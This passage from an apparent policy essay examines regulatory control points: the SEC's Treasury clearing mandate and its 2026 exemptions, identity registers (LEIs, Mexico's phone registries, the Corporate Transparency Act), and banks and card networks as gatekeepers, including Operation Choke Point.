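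As with fentanyl, the weakness of the clearing rules was in what they covered. A bank could alter a contract so that it fell outside the legal definition, much as a chemist could alter a molecule so that it was not on the list of controlled substances. Similarly, a company may get around a limit on buying chips by renting them in a foreign data centre.

### Control through membership: the Treasury rule

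The SEC's next mandate depends on who belongs to a clearing house. It covers two markets for Treasury securities, the federal government's bonds. In the cash market, firms buy and sell the bonds outright. In the repo market, a firm sells them and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price, so a repo works as a short-term loan with the bonds as collateral.

The rule, which the SEC adopted in December 2023, applies to traders indirectly, through clearing houses. According to the SEC's *Reopening of Comment Period; Notices of Request for Exemptive Relief*, each Treasury clearing house must have written policies "reasonably designed" to make its members submit all their eligible trades for clearing. A member must clear an eligible repo even if the other side is a hedge fund or a foreign bank that has not joined a clearing house. The requirement for cash trades is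 narrower and mainly covers trades that go through certain brokers or are with other securities dealers. Trades between two non-members do not have to be cleared.

This design gives the SEC influence over firms it does not regulate, because clearing houses must register with it but many firms that trade Treasuries do not have to. The design also follows Van Loo's advice to assign the checking to whichever party the other needs more. A dealer could escape the rule by resigning its membership, but it would lose the benefits of netting and still have to clear its trades with members.

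A member might instead pass its trades through an affiliate that is not a member. The 2023 rule closed that route by allowing a member to leave repo with an affiliate uncleared only if the affiliate cleared all its other eligible repo. One remaining gap is open-ended repo, which either side can end on any day. The requirement does not cover it, so dealers could rewrite some overnight loans in that form.

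Much of the Treasury repo market used clearing houses before the rule required it. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee is a group of banks and investors that advises the Treasury. Its *Central Clearing Implementation* (2026) cites estimates by the government's Office of Financial Research that clearing houses handled 45% of Treasury repo in the first eight months of 2025, and that the rule would have covered 77%. About 58% of the repo covered by the rule was therefore already cleared. Repo that members clear for clients through the main service of this kind rose from $1.1 trillion at the end of 2023 to $2.9 trillion two years later. Some of this growth was preparation for the rule, but money market funds also had more cash to lend, and dealers already had a financial reason to net their repo.

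### Deadlines and readiness

The SEC has postponed both deadlines by a year. Members must clear eligible cash trades from 31 December 2026 and eligible repo from 30 June 2027, and the SEC still listed those dates in September 2026.

The cash market is close to ready. The DESK's *US Treasury clearing readiness assessed* reports that the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC), long the only Treasury clearing house, surveyed its members in 2026. FICC was already clearing more than $1.2 trillion of cash trades and expected another $300 billion to $400 billion, so at least three-quarters of the eligible trade was already being cleared. Of the members who replied, 79% had the accounts they needed. FICC earns fees from clearing and has an interest in reporting progress, but it can count its own volumes directly.

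Repo is further behind because more firms need new contracts, which can take months or years to negotiate. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee warned in May 2026 that clearing might not be available to every participant in every region by the deadline. Alexander (2026), in *Asian firms betting on exemptions from UST clearing mandate*, reports that 51% of firms in the Asia-Pacific region had not started compliance programmes by late September and were hoping to be exempted from the rule outside the United States.

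### The exemptions of 2026

These firms got part of what they hoped for. In June 2026 the SEC exempted certain repo between private funds and subsidiaries that clear on their behalf. On 30 October it exempted a much larger group of trades, as EconoTimes' *SEC Narrows Treasury Clearing Scope for Some Foreign and Affiliate Repos* (2026) reports. Members can now leave repo with most kinds of affiliate uncleared. Previously, the exemption covered only affiliates that were banks, broker-dealers or similar firms. Some repo with foreign clients is also exempt if the trade goes through a foreign member, a member's foreign affiliate or an American member's foreign branch.

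Foreign banks had asked for relief because a trade between two non-American firms would otherwise have to clear in the United States if either belonged to an American clearing house. The eight largest American banks objected that an open exemption would split the market in two and encourage evasion. These banks had a commercial interest in limiting their foreign rivals' advantage, but the history of footnote 563 makes their warning credible.

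The SEC settled on a cap under which a firm's exempt foreign repo must stay below a set percentage of its cleared and exempt repo combined, as Gayed (2026) explains in *The SEC Opened a Repo Clearing Exit*. The limit is 25% when the repo requirement starts in June 2027 and falls in steps to 10% after June 2030. A firm that clears $90 billion could therefore leave up to $30 billion uncleared at first, but only $10 billion once the limit reaches 10%. The calculation includes repo that the firm clears voluntarily, so clearing more at home lets it leave more uncleared abroad. Firms with less than $5 billion of exempt foreign repo don't have to meet the percentage test. Every firm that uses the exemption must attest its compliance to each clearing house it belongs to.

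The cap matters because American groups may be able to get around the definition of a foreign client in the same way that dealers got around the swaps guidance. In the version the SEC published for comment in August, a foreign company did not qualify if an American company guaranteed its side of the trade. An American group could make a foreign subsidiary eligible by withdrawing the guarantee, as the swaps dealers did. A bank could do this for every contract it had under the 2013 guidance, but under the October order the member on the other side of the trade soon reaches the cap.

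According to official estimates that Gayed cites, the United States had about $4.9 trillion of uncleared bilateral repo a day between July 2025 and February 2026, and about 53% of it crossed a border. The rule was likely to move about $1.5 trillion of the total into clearing, though that estimate predates the October exemptions. Most of the rest either uses collateral other than Treasuries or is between affiliates. Until after June 2027, it won't be clear how many firms will restructure their trades to stay outside clearing.

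### Putting the risk in one place

A clearing house concentrates the risks that its members used to bear separately. This has worked well in some severe tests. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the London clearing house LCH closed out Lehman's swaps, which had a face value of about $9 trillion, without using up the margin Lehman had posted. It worked less well ten years later at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm, where a single Norwegian power trader defaulted. The loss exceeded the trader's margin and took about €107 million from the default fund, roughly two-thirds of what the other members had paid in.

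Compulsory clearing increases the damage such a failure could do, because the same large banks belong to most of the important clearing houses and would all suffer at once. It also weakens the regulator's hold over the clearing house. The SEC can revoke a clearing agency's registration, but it could hardly do so to the only company clearing Treasuries without halting much of the market. Dodd-Frank allows the Federal Reserve to lend to the most important clearing houses in an emergency, so the public carries some of the risk.

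Clearing houses protect themselves by asking for more margin when prices move sharply, which is when members find it hardest to pay. In January 2021, during the surge in GameStop shares, the clearing house for American shares asked the broker Robinhood for about $3 billion before the market opened. It waived more than half of that the same morning, but Robinhood still stopped its customers from buying GameStop and several other shares.

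Members also disagree about who should pay for protection against a member's bankruptcy. Law360's *Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review* reports that the SEC has put off a decision on a Treasury clearing house's proposed new fund for this purpose. Smaller brokers complain that they would be paying to cover the largest members. Firms that aren't members also depend on those large members, because in nearly all cleared Treasury repo the dealer on the other side of the trade also clears it. A client that wants to trade with five dealers therefore generally needs five clearing arrangements.

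The SEC has approved two competitors to FICC, one run by the futures exchange company CME and the other by ICE. CME set 7 December 2026 as its opening date. *CME faces battle for clients after Treasuries clearing approval* (Pielichata, 2025) found that some FICC members were not ready to commit to a 2026 start. Competition would make the market less dependent on a single company, but dealers who split their positions between clearing houses would lose some of the netting that makes clearing cheap. If the dealer in the earlier example cleared its $10 billion position at one clearing house and the opposite $8 billion at another, it would owe margin on $18 billion instead of $2 billion, unless the two clearing houses agreed to recognise each other's positions.

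## Registers and the duty to check them

A clearing house sees every trade it guarantees, so it can check its members itself. With most registers, an office keeps the list while the dealing happens elsewhere, so an unregistered person can keep dealing until somebody checks the register. The fifth premise, the duty to check, is about who must do this.

Registers come in three kinds. A recording register lists people or things, and an unregistered person faces no consequence until an official notices. The keeper of an excluding register can refuse an entry, remove one, or cut off anyone without one. With a consulted register, brokers, customers or others whom an unregistered person needs must check the list before they deal. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed this kind of duty for buyers of AI models.

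Vehicle number plates show why a visible mark helps. Anyone can see whether a car has a plate, a witness can write the number down, and a police camera can compare thousands of plates an hour with the official database. But checking that an entry belongs to the person using it is much harder than checking that it exists. If a thief copies the plate of a similar car, the camera finds a valid entry and the fine goes to an innocent owner.

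The registers below cover companies that trade securities, mobile phone lines and company owners.

| Register | Who checks | When | Against what | If unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number plates | Police and cameras | On the road | Vehicle database | Fine or seizure |
| EU company identifiers, 2018 | Investment firm | Before a trade | Public database | The firm may not trade for the client |
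| Mexican phone lines, 2010 | Nobody, reliably | – | – | Threatened cut-off, which a court delayed |
| Mexican phone lines, 2026 | Phone company | At registration | Official identity document | Line suspended, except for emergencies |
| US company owners, 2024 | Federal investigators | If they suspect something | The company's own report | Possible fine or prison, but business continues |

### No LEI, no trade

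The legal entity identifier, or LEI, is a 20-character code for a company, fund or other legal body that takes part in financial trades. Accredited issuers check each applicant's details against official sources where they can, and publish the details in a free database. The holder is supposed to confirm the details every year, usually paying a fee to do so.

The EU's MiFID II market rules, which took effect on 3 January 2018, forbid investment firms from acting for a client that needs an LEI but doesn't have one. According to Markets Media's *ESMA’s Verena Ross Speaks on LEIs*, people in the industry call this the "no-LEI-no-TRADE" rule. It is hard to ignore because firms must report their trades to a national regulator using the client's LEI. Regulators' systems normally reject a report if the LEI was issued after the trade, as Regulation Tomorrow's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to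 end in July 2018* (2018) explains.

Registrations rose steeply before the rule began. Wolf (2018), in *Legal Entity Identifier News*, counted 105,525 new codes in October 2017, 118,195 in November and 163,059 in December, compared with about 13,000 a month earlier in the year. The total passed one million three days after the rule took effect. Wolf, who ran the foundation in charge of the system, credited the rule with most of this growth. The timing supports his explanation, as does the fact that growth was highest in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, all then in the EU.

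Many clients still had no code two weeks before the rules took effect, so the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, allowed firms to trade for them for six months, provided the firms first collected the documents needed to apply for one. This postponed the penalty for lacking a code, but firms still had to check for one. Issuers produced about 168,000 codes in the first quarter of 2018, against 19,000 a year earlier, according to WatersTechnology's *LEI Uptake Still Brisk Post-Mifid II Deadline*. By June, coverage had improved enough for ESMA to confirm in *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018) that it would not extend the concession.

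The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) found the same pattern across its member countries: firms adopted the LEI where regulators required it, and much less often where it was optional. In most member countries, reporting firms with LEIs accounted for nearly 100% of the privately negotiated derivatives market by value. But even in Canada, the EU and the United States, only 2 to 7% of all eligible entities had an LEI, since companies that don't trade lose nothing by going without one.

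The main weakness is stale data. A-Team Insight reported in 2019 that about 26% of LEIs, some 368,000, had lapsed because their holders missed the annual renewal. A lapsed code still identifies the same company, but the address or parent company recorded with it may be out of date. Only 12 of the Financial Stability Board's member jurisdictions made renewal compulsory for any purpose.

India had the highest renewal rate, at 95.5%. Its central bank had told banks not to renew or increase loans to large borrowers without an LEI, so a borrower could expect its bank to ask again. This probably helped, but such rules can't fully explain the differences between countries, because Finland's renewal rate was 94% and Britain's was 47% when both were under the same EU trading rule.

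An LEI also does not show that its holder is trustworthy. Issuers verify an applicant's existence and identity, but they have no general authority to reject a real company because its owners look suspicious. The European rule therefore keeps out clients who will not identify themselves and helps regulators trace the rest.

### Mexico's phone registers

Mexico created its first national register of mobile phone users, RENAUT, to trace phones used for extortion and kidnapping. CBS News reported that, by some estimates, criminals were making more than 12,000 extortion calls a day, almost all from inside jails.

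The law behind RENAUT dated from 2009, and users had until April 2010 to register, which they could do by texting their details. IEEE Spectrum's *Some Mexico’s Cell Phone Owners Get a Service Reprieve* reports that the register had about 58.3 million entries just after the deadline, while an estimated 24 million of Mexico's 83.5 million subscribers had not registered. The government threatened to cut them off, but the phone company América Móvil won a provisional court order delaying the cutoff for its customers.

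Evidently nobody checked that the details belonged to the sender. Thousands of people protested by registering under the names of celebrities and politicians, and in April 2010 President Felipe Calderón had 5,200 phones in his name, according to Banderas News. The same report included an estimate of more than a million fake names, which would be less than 2% of the register. A register with so few fake names could still miss every phone it was meant to find, because if each criminal phone made ten calls a day, 1,200 phones would be enough for all 12,000 calls.

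The data then leaked, and Global Voices' *Mexican registry for cell phone users sparks privacy concerns* (2021) reports that the authorities discontinued RENAUT after only two months, when it emerged that the database was for sale. Accounts of its lifespan differ, and *Mexico just told 127 million people*, a newsletter by janemurdochcyber, says only that Mexico had abandoned it by 2012. The newsletter adds that the data sold for as little as $500. Buyers could match phone numbers to names and addresses, which is useful for extortion.

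*Mexico's Mobile Registry 'Prevents Crime'* (Mayén, 2010) reported a claim by Mexico's telecommunications regulator that RENAUT was stopping extortion and kidnapping. The regulator made the claim two days before the registration deadline, too early to have good evidence. There appears to be no rigorous study of whether phone registers reduce crime, in Mexico or elsewhere, and RENAUT's false entries and leak are reasons to doubt that it reduced crime much.

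In 2021, Mexico's Congress approved a second register that would have collected fingerprints or facial scans. Biometrics make it harder to register under someone else's name, but a person can't replace a fingerprint after a leak. Critics had good reason to worry about leaks, since the country's electoral roll had been on sale online in 2013 and 2.3 million clinical records had leaked in 2018. The law included penalties for registering false data and misusing the records, according to CMS's *Controversy in Mexico around the creation of the National Registry*, but penalties don't recover leaked data. A court rejected the biometric requirement in 2022, according to Particle.news' *Mexico’s Mobile Line Registry Accelerates as Carriers Activate Portals*.

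Mexico's third attempt to register mobile lines began on 9 January 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Mobile line registration in Mexico* explains that phone companies must link every line to a customer. Customers must show an official identity document, and Mexicans must also give their population registry code. By 19 June, only 61.4 million of 144 million active lines had been registered, according to Riviera Maya News' *Mexico Extends Mobile Phone Registration Deadline to October 28*. The regulator cancelled the June deadline and set new ones by the last digit of each number, according to The Guadalajara Reporter's *New deadlines for cellphone registration* (2026). Numbers ending in 0 had until 15 August, and the last group has until 31 December.

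Suspending phone lines seems to have quickly led ordinary users to register. Riviera Maya News' *Mexico Reactivates 3.6 Million Suspended Cellphone Lines* reports that 3,627,213 numbers ending in 0 returned to service between 16 and 25 August, presumably because their users had registered. If last digits are evenly spread, that is about a quarter of all lines ending in 0.

The staggered deadlines also make it possible to measure the effect on crime. A phone number's last digit is close to random, so researchers could compare extortion complaints about numbers ending in 0 with complaints about numbers whose deadline came later. If complaints about the first group fell while the total stayed the same, criminals probably switched numbers.

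Criminals can also get around the rule by paying someone to register a line or stealing a phone that is already registered. They can use a foreign SIM card too, because the duty covers only lines from Mexican providers. The scheme includes one sensible defence against borrowed identities, a lookup service that shows people which numbers are linked to their own registry code. It helps only if people use it, and it can't expose someone who has willingly lent their name.

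In 2010 a critic in Banderas News warned that poor rural users who lost service might never get another phone account. The current scheme partly addresses this objection. Registration is free, and suspended lines can still call emergency numbers and receive earthquake alerts, according to Mexico News Daily's *Missed the deadline?*. But the scheme still cuts off ordinary service for people without valid papers, and it doesn't cut off extortionists who register under a borrowed identity.

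### The Corporate Transparency Act

A shell company, which exists only on paper, can hold a bank account or a house without revealing who controls it. The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 so that investigators could find out. The Act required most corporations, limited liability companies and similar bodies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. The report gave each owner's name, birth date, address and identity document number.

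GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, puts the number of companies that had to file at about 32.6 million. The Act exempted 23 categories of company, most of them already overseen by another regulator. One category was large operating companies, those with more than 20 full-time employees, over $5 million in yearly receipts and an American office. The duty fell mostly on small businesses because these larger companies were exempt and a shell company looks like a very small business.

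Most companies had until 1 January 2025 to file beneficial ownership reports. About 9.5 million reports had arrived by early December 2024, and another million were coming in each week, according to PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports*. Court orders then suspended the deadline. By March 2026 the database held 16.4 million reports, about half the number expected.

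FinCEN had built a recording register. A company that did not file could still sign contracts, open accounts and buy property, so compliance depended entirely on the expected penalty. The company's owners risked a fine or prison, but only if an investigator noticed the missing filing.

The Act allowed banks to search the database with a customer's consent. But according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), by March 2026 FinCEN had given access only to its own staff, six law enforcement agencies and one Treasury office. The agencies made little use of it, and their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and mostly stayed low. FinCEN attributed the decline to lawsuits and changes to the programme, but the courts did not suspend the deadline until December, so the suspension cannot explain the first drop. Three of the six agencies, including the FBI, have since left.

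The reports also relied on companies to tell the truth, and a company that hides its real owner is unlikely to name that owner to FinCEN. A launderer can pay a stand-in to pose as the owner. According to GAO, a California finance executive who pleaded guilty in 2020 to running an unlicensed money transmitter had other people open accounts to hide his control.

### The exemption of March 2025

On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or American companies. An interim rule on 26 March exempted all companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but could leave out their American owners. By GAO's count, the number of companies covered fell from about 32.5 million to about 124,000.

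The Treasury's main reason was cost. The Federal Register notice *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) cites FinCEN's earlier estimate that initial reports would cost $21.7 billion in the first year, or about $670 per company, and nearly all of these companies were honest. That cost is a strong objection to a register that hardly anyone consulted, though it could equally have been a reason to let banks consult it.

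The notice accepted that the exemption could increase the risk of financial crime, but said that banks' own checks on the owners of new corporate customers would reduce it. In February 2026 FinCEN loosened those checks as well. Banks now have to identify a company's owners when it opens its first account. They have to repeat the check for later accounts only if they have reason to doubt the information or their own risk procedures require it.

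The exemption also made the remaining duty easy to avoid. A foreigner can generally form a company in the United States on the same terms as a resident, and that company counts as domestic. Someone who wants to stay hidden can therefore set up an American company instead of registering a foreign one.

State registers leave much of the gap open. Thirty states require the names of a limited liability company's members or managers, but a manager need not be an owner. Delaware does not require the names of either. New York passed its own ownership disclosure law but used the federal definition of who must report. The Treasury later narrowed that definition, so New York's law now covers only companies formed abroad.

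A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. FinCEN also plans to delete the information it holds on Americans, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the reporting duty and stop the deletion. They argue that the Treasury has in effect repealed an Act of Congress. The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) reports the Treasury's answer that the Act lets it exempt classes of companies.

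Other states want the Act itself struck down. In June, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general urged the Supreme Court to hear a constitutional challenge, arguing that regulating companies is the states' job (Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026)).

Deletion would protect millions of honest owners from a leak like Mexico's. But the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) warns that the records might include evidence of unsolved crimes, and says FinCEN intends to finish deleting them by February 2027. The lawsuit has not yet changed anyone's duties, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether deletion has begun. If the states win after the deletion is complete, FinCEN will have to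 collect most of the reports again.

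## The incentives of private gatekeepers: banks and payment networks

Now that American companies don't have to report their owners, investigators depend more on banks to find out who controls a company. Nearly every country makes its banks check their customers and report suspicious ones. But a bank earns money from the people it must screen, and when it wrongly turns someone away, that person bears most of the loss. The sixth premise, gatekeeper incentives, fails if these incentives lead banks to check carelessly or refuse whole groups of lawful customers.

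### What the law asks of a bank

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. The Financial Action Task Force, which a group of governments set up in 1989, turned similar duties into an international standard that more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow. The rules about customers' identity are called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and they are the model for proposals to have cloud computing companies check their customers.

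The work has four steps, and the American version is typical:

1. **Identify.** Before opening an account, the bank collects the customer's name, address, date of birth and identity number, and verifies them.
2. **Monitor.** Software compares each customer's transactions with what the bank would expect. It might raise an alert if a corner shop began receiving transfers from twenty foreign companies.
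3. **Report.** Staff review the alerts. If they suspect a crime involving $5,000 or more, they generally have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. They also report every cash transaction above $10,000, however innocent it looks.
4. **Refuse.** The bank turns away people it cannot identify and blocks those on sanctions lists. In most other cases the law lets the bank decide whether to keep a customer.

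A bank therefore combines the three roles that Zittrain took from Kraakman. It is a bouncer when someone applies for an account, a chaperone while the account is open, and a whistleblower when it files a report. The law forbids the bank to tell customers about a report and protects it if they sue over one. This immunity avoids part of the problem that Tuch raised because it covers only the report, so prosecutors can still charge a bank that files reports but knowingly keeps moving criminal proceeds.

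### Why banks check too little and refuse too much

Suppose a bank is considering accounts for small firms that send migrants' wages abroad. Each firm would earn the bank $20,000 a year in profit, but one in a hundred launders money. A launderer costs the bank $5 million in penalties if regulators trace the money to the bank. A thorough check catches 90% of launderers. The table shows the bank's expected profit per firm, ignoring the small profit lost by rejecting launderers.

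| Chance of a penalty | Cost of a check | Accept all, unchecked | Check each firm | Refuse all | Best for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10,000 | $17,500 | $9,750 | 0 | Accept all |
| 50% | $10,000 | −$5,000 | $7,500 | 0 | Check |
| 50% | $20,000 | −$5,000 | −$2,500 | 0 | Refuse all |

In the last case, the 99 honest firms in every hundred lose their accounts, but the bank's calculation leaves out their losses. Higher penalties don't solve this, because a penalty above $20 million would lead the bank to refuse everyone in the second case too, where it now checks carefully. Cheaper checks would help, as would a rule that penalised the bank only for failing to take reasonable steps.

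TD Bank resembled the first case. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Its managers had held the compliance budget flat for years, and between 2018 and 2024 its systems failed to monitor about 92% of its transactions by volume. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and some employees took gift cards from one of the networks.

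Merchants Bank of California was closer to the last case. It handled most of the money that Somalis in the United States sent home until February 2015, when it closed the accounts of the firms that transferred the money. Somalia had almost no formal banking system, so a bank could do little to check who received the money.

Banks have a similar bias toward reporting too much. An unnecessary report takes some staff time, while failing to file a required one can lead to a fine. The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that raising fines for missed reports can make the system less informative, because banks report so much that investigators cannot pick out the cases that matter.

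### Costs and results

In the year to September 2023, FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). These banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Investigators followed up 4% of the reports from the median bank.

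The figure comes from an institute that wants lighter rules, and it understates how much investigators use the reports, because they can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. In the early 2020s, the main suspect appeared in a bank's filings in more than 80% of the criminal cases that American tax investigators recommended for prosecution. But that doesn't show how many cases would have failed without the filings, and with about 25 million new filings a year, many suspects would appear in them anyway.

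In 2020, GAO examined compliance costs at 11 banks. They were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. As with permits, the fixed cost is proportionally larger for small firms.

It is much harder to show that the system reduces crime. The UN drugs office estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized less than 1% of it. Ronald Pol calculated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that compliance costs more than a hundred times as much as governments recover from criminals. Recovered money is a poor measure of success because it doesn't count launderers who give up or have to pay middlemen higher fees. But after several decades there is no good estimate of how much crime the rules deter, and the known results are small for such an expensive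 system.

### The loss of correspondent banking

Small banks abroad have also lost access. A bank in the Caribbean that wants to send dollars usually needs an account at a larger bank, called its correspondent, which makes the payments for it. The correspondent can examine the Caribbean bank but rarely knows that bank's customers, whose payments can expose it to penalties.

*On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the number of active correspondents fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments through them grew. The number fell more in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money, which suggests that correspondents were responding at least partly to real risks. But they withdrew from a whole bank or country at a time, so honest exporters and families lost service along with money launderers.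 Low profits also contributed, and the count alone doesn't show how much of the decline each cause explains.

### The banks behind spam

Banks have a better record at the narrower task of refusing to take card payments for sellers of counterfeit goods. Around 2010, much junk email advertised medicines, imitation watches or pirated software. The spammers were usually freelancers who earned commission from an affiliate programme, a business that ran the online shops, took the customers' money and sent the goods.

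Researchers on the Click Trajectories project, whose main study appeared in 2011, looked for the stage where an intervention would hurt this trade most. According to Savage (2013), one of the researchers, they wanted a resource that was expensive for the sellers to replace. They followed links in spam to see which companies supplied the web addresses and hosted the shops. They also ordered goods, using a different prepaid Visa card each time, and worked with the card's issuer to identify the bank that received the money. They traced 76 purchases to 13 banks, three of which handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

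Web addresses were concentrated too, with a single Russian company having registered almost 40% of them. Closing it down would have achieved little, because about 900 other accredited companies sold addresses, often for about a dollar. A seller could replace a suspended address within minutes, but replacing a bank took days or weeks because the new bank had to examine the business first, and few banks wanted such customers.

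Sellers could also lose money held by their old bank. Banks commonly kept back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. Over 180 days, a programme with $2 million in monthly sales would have had $1.2 million at stake. Profits could also be thin. In Savage's breakdown, profit is 16.3% of revenue, so a rise of five percentage points in processing fees would remove almost a third of it.

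These findings support a prediction that Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley made in 2005. Their article *The promise of Internet intermediary liability* argued that payment companies make effective control points because they are so few that wrongdoers struggle to move elsewhere. It also proposed "hot lists" of parties that payment companies must not serve. It was less hopeful about activities that people can carry on through peer-to-peer networks, and warned that honest users would bear part of the cost of any such scheme.

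### What happened when card networks cut merchants off

From mid-2011 Visa tightened its rules on banks that served risky online merchants, demanding more capital and closer checks and raising its fines. A bank that kept breaking the rules could lose the right to open merchant accounts. The White House's coordinator for intellectual property had helped to negotiate a faster complaints process. A brand owner could buy a counterfeit, send the evidence to the card network, and have the network press the seller's bank to act.

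In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes through these changes for about two years. Their 429 successful orders went through 30 banks, and they obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows where each programme's next successful order went after one of its accounts fell out of use.

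| | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 44 | 16 | 141 | 32 |
| Next order at same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Next order at different bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from their banks, but it is less clear from these figures whether complaints also drove sellers out of business. Pharmacy programmes were no more likely to stop after a complaint than without one, and the difference for software could be due to chance because there were only 16 accounts. Some orders may also have failed because the sellers suspected the researchers.

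The better evidence for software comes from the sellers. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every programme that sold its products, and complained again whenever one found a new bank. One programme told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for another processor. A participant in an underground forum wrote that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed" (OEM is the trade's name for pirated software). Savage later estimated that 90% of software programmes had folded. Pharmacies suffered less. They were more profitable, and the drug companies' complaints were less comprehensive.

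Sellers who survived found several ways around the controls:

- **Changing the goods.** Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products. It could then no longer complain about them, and their banks kept serving them. Pharmacies began to offer generic versions of branded drugs for the same reason.
- **Disguising the sale.** In 2010 about 90% of pharmacy sales carried the correct industry code. After Visa singled out those codes for closer scrutiny, the share of miscoded sales rose to almost 70%. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency.
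- **Screening the customers.** Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned buyers to confirm orders, and some asked for a driving licence. One spammer complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. The illegal pharmacies had brought in their own identity checks, and these drove away customers.

By 2016, according to McCoy (2016), rogue payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators. Test purchases were therefore becoming harder to make.

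Sellers who turned to other payment methods had little success. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked customer records of vDOS, a site that sold attacks that knocked websites offline. When vDOS lost access to PayPal and switched to Bitcoin, customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to start paying in Bitcoin. Most people were unfamiliar with Bitcoin then, so the result may not hold for buyers today.

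Card networks could detect misconduct by banks more easily than banking regulators can. Risky merchants paid processing fees of 10% or more, compared with under 2% for ordinary shops, so a bank had good reason to ignore counterfeiting. But anyone could prove that a bank was serving a counterfeiter by placing an order for a few tens of dollars. Brand owners were glad to do this because they were losing sales to counterfeiters, much as licensed radio stations report intruders on their frequencies. There is no equivalent test purchase for money laundering, and the victims of the original crime seldom know which bank holds the proceeds.

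### Power without a hearing

The same process could cut off an honest merchant. A brand owner complains, a card network passes the complaint on, and a bank closes the account to avoid a fine, all under private contracts. Van Loo's criticism in *The New Gatekeepers* applies here. When a government makes firms enforce the law, the firms' decisions lack the transparency and public consultation expected of an agency, and courts are unlikely to overturn them. Van Loo also sees possible advantages, since a company that sells directly to the public may care more about complaints than an auditor does, and regulators already supervise the largest firms. He considers the practice too new to judge firmly.

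Courts have sometimes stepped in when an official's pressure was visible. In 2015 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving Backpage, a classifieds site that carried sex advertisements, after the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to them. A federal appeals court held that the sheriff had violated the site's right to free speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association pursue a similar claim against a former New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to stop doing business with the group. Both claimants could identify an official who had singled them out. A customer who receives only a letter closing an account has nobody to sue except the bank, and such a suit is hard to win because banks can usually choose their customers.

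### Operation Choke Point

In early 2013 the US Justice Department began an investigation, later known as Operation Choke Point, into banks that helped fraudulent merchants take money from consumers' accounts. The department sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors. Its first settlement, in January 2014, was with Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina, which paid $1.2 million. The bank had earned about $850,000 in fees from a processor that moved some $2.4 billion through the bank. Customers or their banks had reversed more than 30% of some merchants' charges, a strong sign of fraud because the normal rate is under 2%.

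Critics, led by Republicans in the House of Representatives, accused the Justice Department of trying to destroy lawful businesses it disliked, especially payday lenders, which make short-term loans at high interest. They pointed to a 2011 list by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, of about 30 types of merchant it associated with high risk. The list put sellers of guns, ammunition and pornography alongside outright frauds. In an internal memo, department staff accepted that banks might be dropping legitimate lenders but saw no reason to change their plans.

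The department and consumer groups replied that the department was pursuing banks that had ignored evidence of fraud. The department's ethics office reported in 2015 that department lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders. The FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had played little part in the operation, but that its list had led some bankers to think the agency disapproved of the businesses named.

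The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014, and the Justice Department announced in August 2017 that the operation was over. In 2019 the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders without paying them, but acknowledged that some employees had treated such lenders in ways that broke its policies.

The case against Four Oaks was sound, because the bank could see the reversed charges and had profited from ignoring them. The list was much harder to defend. It didn't make any business illegal, and it gave the businesses no way to clear their names. But a banker who saw a small customer's industry on it had good reason to close the account, since the likely cost of an investigation exceeded the profit. Officials could therefore influence who got a bank account without using any formal power to refuse. No one knows how many lawful businesses lost accounts as a result.

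### The debanking measures of 2025 and 2026

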